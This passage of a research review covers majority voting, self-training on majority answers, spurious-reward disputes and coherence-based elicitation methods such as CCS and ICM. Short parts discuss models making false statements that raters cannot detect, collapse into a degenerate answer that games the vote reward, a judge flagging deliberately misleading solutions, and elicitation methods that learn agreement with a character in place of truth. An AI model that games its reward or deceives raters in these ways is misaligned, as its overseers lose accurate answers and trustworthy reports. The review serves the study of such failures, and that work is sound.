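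Even a perfect way of choosing among the samples would leave many errors. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from recent mathematics contests. A vote among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases. Doubling the number of samples from 8 to 16 did not consistently help. One model's score rose by 3.3 points, another's rose by 0.2, and the third's fell by 1.7, though the comparison is rough because the two votes used different samples.

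### When voting lowers accuracy

As the theory predicts, extra votes help on some questions and hurt on others. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tracked accuracy on each question for four models, two of them reasoning models, with up to 128 samples. On some questions the models were always right or always wrong, so voting changed nothing. On others, accuracy rose towards 100% or fell towards zero as the number of votes grew. Most questions reached their best accuracy with few samples. A minority that improved slowly accounted for most of the benefit of a large vote.

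The losses are easiest to see on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without long reasoning on GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These percentages overstate the harm because they include nearly every question on which the model gave the right answer at least once but lost the vote. If a model is right in 2 samples out of 64, losing the vote lowers its accuracy on that question by only 3 points. But the largest loss was 47 points, on a question that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in almost half of its samples.

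Agreement among samples also predicted accuracy poorly on these questions, unlike on GSM8K. Where Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed most, its majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was right 28.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Accepting the majority answer from eight samples when they mostly agreed, and otherwise taking a vote among 64, saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy.

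Reports of losses in stronger models are less convincing. Loo found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on MATH-500 peaked at around 10 samples and slipped after 15, and attributed the drop to errors in the additional samples. But Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the drop may have come from that model's mistakes. The test also had only 250 questions, so Flash-Lite's 0.4-point gain on HotpotQA, a test that combines facts from several documents, amounts to a single question. In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics problems with pictures. Voting raised the score of the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 69.67% to 79.62%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash slipped from 84.83% to 84.36%. All the scores are consistent with a test of 211 questions, in which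 case Gemini's drop was also a single question.

Voting helps most on questions that a model can solve but often gets wrong. For the strongest models, those questions are now much harder than anything in GSM8K or MATH-500.

### From voting to training

Voting doesn't change the model's weights, so it measures the benefit of agreement separately from any effect of training. The gain comes from eliciting ability the model already had, since the model itself produced every winning answer. It doesn't count as capability spillover because Wang and colleagues set out to improve reasoning and had no safety aim.

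We can't tell from these experiments whether training for agreement has the same effect, because training on one question, unlike voting on it, can also change the answers to others. As a next step, Wang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a model on data from its own votes so that it could give the better answer in a single attempt.

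## Training experiments that reward the model's own majority answer

Training a model to match its own majority answer raises its mathematics scores, sometimes by nearly as much as training on the true answers. This is the most direct evidence that optimizing for consistency can make a model more capable, but the size of the effect is harder to estimate. Much of the gain probably comes from eliciting abilities the model already had. Some of the largest published gains come from a model that also improves when its rewards are random, and accuracy can collapse if training runs for too long.

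### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Training with a majority-vote reward repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses to a question that has no answer attached.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response that ends in that answer, and 0 to the others.
4. Update the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely, then repeat with more questions and the updated model.

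Suppose a model gives ten responses to the question about the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and six end in 7 and four in 14. The average reward is 0.6, so the reward for each 7 is 0.4 above average and the reward for each 14 is 0.6 below. Training makes 7 more likely and 14 less likely. If six responses had ended in 14, training would have favored 14 just as strongly. If all ten agree, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

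The idea grew out of simpler kinds of self-training. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on the chains of thought that reached its majority answer. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad and colleagues (2024) turned the votes into preferences between pairs of answers. Both methods ran for only one or a few rounds. In 2025 two groups used the vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, which lets the majority answers used as labels improve along with the model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that the vote requires no extra computation, because developers who use reinforcement learning typically sample 16 to 64 responses per question anyway.

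### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, then tested it on the same questions. The paper calls this test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model generated 64 responses for the majority vote and was trained on 32 of them. The table shows single-sample accuracy before and after training. AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

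| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
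| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% | – |

Nearly all the mathematics scores rose, most of them by a lot. The exception is Mistral-Nemo on AIME, where the model had almost no correct answers to reinforce. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on any one of the benchmarks, it also improved on the others. On MATH-500, its learning curve came close to that of a copy that Zuo and colleagues trained on the true answers to the same test questions.

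Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on problems of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems were also its longest, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably reaching the token limit or failing to state its answer in the expected form. After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest problems, a gain of 45 points, and its responses to them averaged 624 tokens. Its score on the hardest problems rose by 17 points.

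Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote among 64 samples on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% in Zuo and colleagues' experiment. A tidier response format can't easily explain this result, and neither can sharpening each answer separately. A vote already discards most stray failures, so a gain this large suggests that training changed which answers the model settles on.

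### Why a reward that is often wrong can still work

When training on AIME 2024 began, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. Most wrong responses therefore differed from the most common answer, even when that answer was also wrong, and correctly received a reward of 0.

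This can't be the whole explanation, because the few responses that do receive a reward matter most. Suppose that three of ten responses to the divisor question end in 14, one ends in the correct answer, 7, and the other six end in six different wrong numbers. Six of the ten rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the wrong answer, 14.

Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many questions and applies the total to a shared set of weights. They found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong pseudo-label therefore does little damage unless the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

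They write the update from majority-vote rewards as

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp$$

where $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that the true answers would have produced for the same batch of questions. The number $\beta$ measures how much of that update is lost, which mostly just slows training down. $E_\perp$ is the part of the update that points in an unrelated direction. Correct rewards on different questions tend to teach some of the same habits, so in a large batch of $B$ questions their total grows in proportion to $B$. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total grows only as $\sqrt{B}$. Once the batch is large enough for the shared signal to dominate (about 50 questions in one of their tests), quadrupling its size halves the relative error.

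The errors turned out to be nearly unrelated. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, they were roughly 30 to 60 times less aligned with one another than the updates from true answers were. The batch contained 76 questions with a wrong majority answer and a mix of right and wrong responses. On 82% of these, the combined update still made a correct answer more likely.

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted true labels to separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern. The last column of the table estimates how closely the direction of each expected update matches that of the true-label update. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that training pushes the model away from the correct behaviour. Sampling error can take the estimate slightly above 1.

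| Reward, tested on Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Rewards that are wrong | Alignment with true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. It therefore rewarded brevity on every question, and those errors added up. Majority voting should fail in the same way when a model makes the same mistake on many questions, for example because it has learned a common misconception. It may also fail when training repeats the same questions so often that their errors accumulate.

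Majority-vote training and true-label training produce different models even where their updates nearly match. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from true labels. But it had raised the score of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for true labels. The model trained on majority votes had mostly learned to give its existing majority answer on the first try.

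Training also corrected some of the model's wrong majority answers on problems it had not trained on, though this was a smaller part of the change. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

### Collapse

Shafayat and colleagues used larger training sets and trained for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When they trained on the MATH training set or older AIME problems, majority-vote rewards did about as well as true labels and roughly doubled the original model's score. When they trained on the third and hardest collection, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and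 then fell sharply, while the model trained on true labels kept improving. The same thing happened with the MATH training set after more than two passes through the data.

As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward rose sharply. The model had learned the degenerate solution of giving the same final answer to every question, preceded by nearly random text. This fits Wilson and colleagues' explanation, because always giving one answer is rewarded on every question and so pushes the weights in a consistent direction. Wilson and colleagues' own runs may have been too short to show a collapse. They covered about 5,100 questions (20 steps of 256), whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 when its accuracy peaked.

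Test-time training on a small benchmark seems to be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer to a given question nearly every time. With no disagreement left, it had nothing more to learn, and its accuracy levelled off without collapsing.

They tested three remedies for larger training sets:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point.
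- **Freezing the labels.** Taking every pseudo-label from the original model made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented a collapse through three passes and matched true-label training on the full set. The model's own level of agreement was good enough to pick out the easy problems.

Early stopping requires some true answers, but the method is meant to work without them. The evidence on frozen labels, which come from the original model, is mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that they were nearly as accurate as fresh labels but reproduced far less of the update that true labels would give.

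Training can also reinforce a wrong majority answer without collapsing, which is harder to notice. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by checking answers with outside tools. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and separately marking some answers as wrong. In a later comparison on AMC, that method scored 71.0%, barely above the 70.3% of plain majority-vote training.

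### Learning from the majority's reasoning

That comparison comes from *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026). The paper's method, CANON, uses the reasoning behind the majority answer as well as the answer. It samples 32 responses to a question and, from those that reached the majority answer, picks the one the model was most confident in. A frozen copy of the model takes this response as a reference solution and computes the probability of each possible next token at every position in all 32 responses. The model in training is given the question but not the reference solution, and learns to match those probabilities.

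The table compares several methods on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Every method used the same 83 AMC questions for training, and the GPQA column shows how well the results carried over to science.

| Method | AMC | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0% | 43.9% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on majority responses | 66.5% | 44.2% | 1.4 |
| Preference training on votes | 66.4% | 44.3% | 1.0 |
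| Majority-vote reward | 70.3% | 45.0% | 8.1 |
| CANON | 76.5% | 48.9% | 1.2 |
| Reward for true answers, 180 steps | 79.6% | 47.6% | 19.2 |

The two older methods barely changed the score, though preference training was at a disadvantage because the 83 questions yielded only 12 usable pairs. CANON did much better than the majority-vote reward at about a seventh of the cost. Training this model with CANON on other benchmarks raised its scores by as much as 12.1 points. Across seven models and five benchmarks, 34 of 35 scores rose.

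Gkountouras and colleagues also varied the text given to the frozen copy. A placeholder with no content gave 66.6% on AMC, almost the same as no training. The majority answer without its reasoning gave 69.5%, and a solution to a different problem gave 69.9%. Most of CANON's gain therefore came from the reasoning about the question being answered.

The benefit depended on whether the majority answer was right and how many responses agreed on it. Across 1,493 results for individual questions, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the majority answer was right but had less than half the votes. It rose by 4.3 points where the majority answer was right and had at least half, since there was less room to improve. Where the majority answer was wrong, accuracy still rose by 2.6 points if that answer had less than half the votes, but fell by 3.0 points if it had at least half. Only 41 results were in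 this last group, but the questions were mostly mathematics, and confident mistakes may be more common in other subjects.

### Agreement with other models

If the problem is that a model repeats its own mistakes, other models' votes might make better labels. Liu tested this with a simpler kind of training, fine-tuning a model on its own responses. The model wrote eight responses to each of 6,000 GSM8K questions, and Liu kept up to two per question that matched a target answer. The target was the model's own majority answer, the majority answer of three other models, or the true answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

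| Model and test | Own majority | Other models' majority | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH-500 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +3.7 | +5.7 | +1.7 |

For the smaller model (1.5B), training for agreement with others worked three times as well on MATH-500 as training for agreement with itself. For the larger one (7B), the two worked about equally well. Liu attributes this to a stronger model's own votes already being reliable. That is plausible, but the models differed in more than size. The 1.5B model had already been trained to follow instructions and the 7B model had not, so the 7B model may have gained more from learning how to format an answer. Liu also ran each experiment only once. Training on true answers gave the 7B model its smallest gain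 on GSM8K, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. Another 7B model, which had been trained to follow instructions, didn't improve with any target, including the true answers.

### Do these gains reflect the reward at all?

Many of these experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves under almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 by rewarding incorrect answers, 27.1 with majority-vote rewards and 29.1 by rewarding correct answers. Taken at face value, these results mean that the information in the vote added only about 6 points to the gain from random rewards.

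Part of the explanation is that the reported starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, under-reported their models' scores before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the dispute, puts the original model at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, the gains shrink to 6.5 points for random rewards and 12.2 for majority-vote rewards. Zuo and colleagues started from a similarly low score of 46.7%, so their 36.7-point gain on MATH-500 would shrink to about 19 points. Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%.

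Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the model. They argue that clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often reasons in code, and its answers tend to be more accurate when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with uninformative rewards raised the share of responses that used code from about 65% to over 90%.

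Another explanation is that the model's earlier training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If so, further training may make it easier for the model to retrieve memorized answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorized. Correct rewards improved its accuracy steadily, while random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best.

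Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work finding that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve under random rewards too. The review treats the cause as an open question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour whenever the model already produces some of it in response to the prompt.

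Outside the Qwen family, majority-vote training works better than random rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse, but Zuo and colleagues' method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by 15.1 points and Mistral-Nemo's by 10.2. Gkountouras and colleagues found gains in three families besides Qwen, including 8.4 points on AMC for Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and their placeholder test rules out the training procedure alone as the cause. The vote therefore carries useful information, although the headline results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B exaggerate its value.

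Leaked test questions are harder to rule out, because most of these benchmarks are older than the models. Gkountouras and colleagues ran one check on AIME 2026, which appeared after their model's training data ended. After training on AMC, the model's majority-vote score rose from 51.7% to 58.6%, but that is a difference of two questions out of 29. Single-sample accuracy did not clearly change.

### Elicitation or new ability?

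Some of CANON's results look like new ability. Sharpening should not help a model solve problems it could never solve before, yet the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 85.5% to 90.4% on AMC and from 46.7% to 63.3% on AIME 2025. It stayed about the same on GPQA and MATH-500.

These figures are less dramatic than they look. The rise on AIME 2025 amounts to five questions out of 30. A model that fails a problem 32 times may also still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of failing all 32. Training that raises its success rate on such a problem from 1% to 10% will usually make the problem look newly solved. That is still a large practical improvement, but the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

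Voted scores are a better guide because they depend little on how reliably the model gives its preferred answer. On the four benchmarks where the model had the most room to improve, CANON raised single-sample accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points but voted accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.3. Wilson and colleagues found a wider gap with majority-vote rewards. Both results suggest that most of the gain comes from elicitation and a smaller part from changes in which answer the model prefers.

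These results indicate how much accuracy a safety team might gain as a side effect if its training also rewarded agreement across samples, though, as with voting, they are not capability spillover in the strict sense. The gain could be several points for a model that is weak relative to the test, but it would be much smaller for a model whose single answers are already almost as good as its votes.

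### Outside mathematics

The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so researchers have mostly tried it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Results on science are mixed. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote rewards changed GPQA scores by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. CANON raised its main model's score from 43.9% to 54.6% when it trained on the GPQA questions themselves, but it reached 62.5% when the frozen copy received a correct solution instead of the majority's. On AMC, that substitution made almost no difference.

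Shared mistakes may be part of the reason. Liu gave GPQA to four models from different developers and found six questions on which all four agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of these were grading errors. In the other four, the models had made the same assumption, such as reporting an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. A habit like that could affect many chemistry questions, and errors of this kind don't cancel out in training.

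Agreement is easier to check for computer programs than for most open-ended answers, because two programs agree if they give the same outputs on the same inputs. In Liu's tests, programs passed 95.2% of the time when all four models agreed and 52.9% when they didn't, but Liu did not train on that signal. Essays and long tasks with many acceptable outcomes have no similarly simple test of agreement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

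One way around this is to have the model judge open-ended answers instead of writing them. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two responses people would prefer, a choice that is easy to decide by majority vote. Developers use such judges to reward other models during training. Majority-vote rewards raised the average score across five benchmarks by 0.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 1.2 and 1.6 for human labels.

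Liang and colleagues' own method did better, at 2.4 and 2.6 points. It combines the current vote with the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, gives no reward when the two cancel out, and adds a small bonus for written critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. The averages don't show that plain majority voting lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 78.8% to 74.2% on RMB, a benchmark of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness.

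## Training experiments that enforce logical and factual coherence

Methods that make a model's answers to different questions consistent with each other usually also raise accuracy, sometimes by ten percentage points or more. But removing contradictions seems to account for only a small part of the improvement, and in some experiments accuracy stalled or fell while coherence kept rising. The larger gains came from methods that also drew out what the model already knew. The most successful of these, internal coherence maximization, came from safety research.

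### Contrast-consistent search

This line of work began with a worry about honesty. A model trained to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make false statements that they can't detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the right answer from a model's activations instead of its output, without using any labels.

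Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". The probe learns by minimizing the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

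The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term pushes one of them towards zero, which rules out the degenerate solution of outputting 0.5 every time. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Training changes only the probe and leaves the model's weights as they were.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still reached 83.8% on UnifiedQA, which suggests that the model's activations still contained the right answers.

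The weakness of CCS is that its loss doesn't measure truth. Suppose every prompt also gives a character's opinion. A probe that outputs 1 for whichever statement the character agrees with, and 0 for the other, has a loss of zero on every question, just as a perfect truth detector would. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that CCS can learn features like this instead of truth. Before training the probe, CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" endings. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method then relies on knowledge being the most prominent remaining difference, which it may not be. The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

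### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a similar safety motive. As models overtake people at more tasks, human labels become a poor guide for training them. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels make sense together, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It scores a labelled set $D$ as

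$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how confidently the model predicts each label $y_i$ given all the other labelled examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking both 7 and 14 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The number $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

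Mutual predictability helps distinguish a correct set of labels from its exact opposite, which CCS could not do. For example, a model might have to label four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Labeling the first two true and their reverses false creates no contradiction, and neither does swapping all four labels. But the model assigns the swapped labels a lower probability, because they conflict with what it has learned about the word "harmless".

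Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches for a good one:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the rest. It favours examples with a logical connection to ones that already have labels.
3. If the new label creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the best score.
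4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it accepts with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time, so the search becomes steadily less willing to take a step backwards.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, and the search can correct earlier labels. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 models. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from different sources, with CCS for comparison. The labels in the "supplied" column are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each comes from one human annotator.

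| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blogs: which author is a man? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

ICM nearly matched the correct answers and beat the human annotators. Wen and colleagues included the blog task because models are much better at it than people, who were right about 60% of the time. All four tasks test judgment, not problem-solving. The GSM8K model, for example, only had to classify finished solutions as correct or incorrect. But a model that judges better can also improve problem-solving if developers use its judgments as a reward in training.

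Wen and colleagues tried this with Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a chat assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way from high-quality human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave both assistants about the same average score. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. The ICM assistant also learned faster, including 2.5 times as fast on chat.

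### What ICM elicits

ICM seems to draw out concepts the model already has. In one test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this definition, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM also works better with more capable models. On TruthfulQA, it did somewhat worse than true labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but roughly matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one.

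Another test compared ICM's labels with correct labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in the prompt, probably because their mistakes fit the model's own concept of correctness.

Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability is responsible for most of the method's accuracy, and that the penalty for logical contradictions mainly prevents degenerate solutions. When they removed the penalty, results on TruthfulQA got only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search nearly always gave every example the same label.

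Simpler methods may work about as well as ICM. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with alternatives that keep only some of its features. One alternative, which repeatedly has the model label examples and then puts those labels into the prompt, produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter who tried ICM on several datasets found that it failed on one, a set of news stories, perhaps because of an unusual prompt format.

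Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as

$$\chi=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

This is the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole set. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but it conditions each answer on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

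The most coherent set of answers may include some that are not the most likely individually. In one example, a model assigns a 30% probability to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more likely on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more likely on fries, also at 35%, but the probability of that combination is only 17.5%. Choosing the most likely answer to each question separately gives mustard and ketchup, while maximizing coherence gives mayonnaise for both. Maximizing coherence in effect applies sharpening to a whole set of answers at once, so it could correct mistakes that a vote on each question would keep.

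Whether coherence training improves accuracy depends on the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the true answers as a set. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that rises with this probability. They caution that the bound describes the worst case and doesn't show that coherence training outperforms other methods in practice.

In their experiment, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered 100 GSM8K questions and then repeatedly answered them again with some of its other answers in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and typically came about halfway through, so later rounds often undid part of the gain, and picking the best round would require an answer key. The model's weights never changed, so this is another case of elicitation. An earlier version of the procedure sometimes collapsed,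 and the researchers stabilized it by drawing about half of the new answers from the original prompt.

Coherence can also help detect deception. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately misleading solutions to hard mathematics problems, and used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters as the judge. The judge assigned higher probabilities to the misleading solutions, but the honest ones helped it more in predicting solutions to related problems.

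### Where these methods fail

Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS also applies to newer methods, because labels can be consistent with each other while tracking the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models, including CCS and the substitute for ICM that uses less compute, but not ICM itself.

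In one experiment, the models had to pick the correct one of two GSM8K solutions. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement is a more prominent feature to the model. If so, a method meant to avoid sycophancy could learn it instead.

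The methods' labels also tended not to depend on the question in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on political statements that had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning. When the researchers asked which statements were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

Two further tests were closer to real safety work. In one, the researchers trained models to recognize malicious computer commands from examples that were 99% or 100% safe, since real attacks are rare. Every method that used these examples did poorly. The only good result came from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a separate, easy task with true labels. In the other test, the researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgments, which have no correct answer, and every method gave about the same confidence on both.

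The most serious problem is that such failures may go unnoticed. ICM is most useful on tasks where people can't supply reliable labels, and on those tasks nobody can check whether it found the right concept.

### Deductive closure training

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the consequences of its own statements. The model writes a set of claims, then writes further claims that would follow from or contradict each one. It then estimates the probability that each claim is true. The method chooses the most probable combination of true and false labels that contains no contradictions, and the model trains on the result. The method can label a plausible claim false if its consequences seem implausible.

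On CREAK, a test of factual claims about people and things, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5% with no outside information. Much of that gain came from simpler steps:

| Training data | CREAK accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 71.7% |
| Original claims only, labelled by the model | 80.0% |
| Claims and consequences, no consistency check | 77.5% |
| Claims and consequences, with consistency check | 83.5% |

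Training on the model's own labels for the original claims produced 8.3 of the 11.8 points. The remaining 3.5 points are within the variation between runs and may be noise. The consistency check did seem to help once the training data included consequences, perhaps because the model's inferences introduced errors that the check removed.

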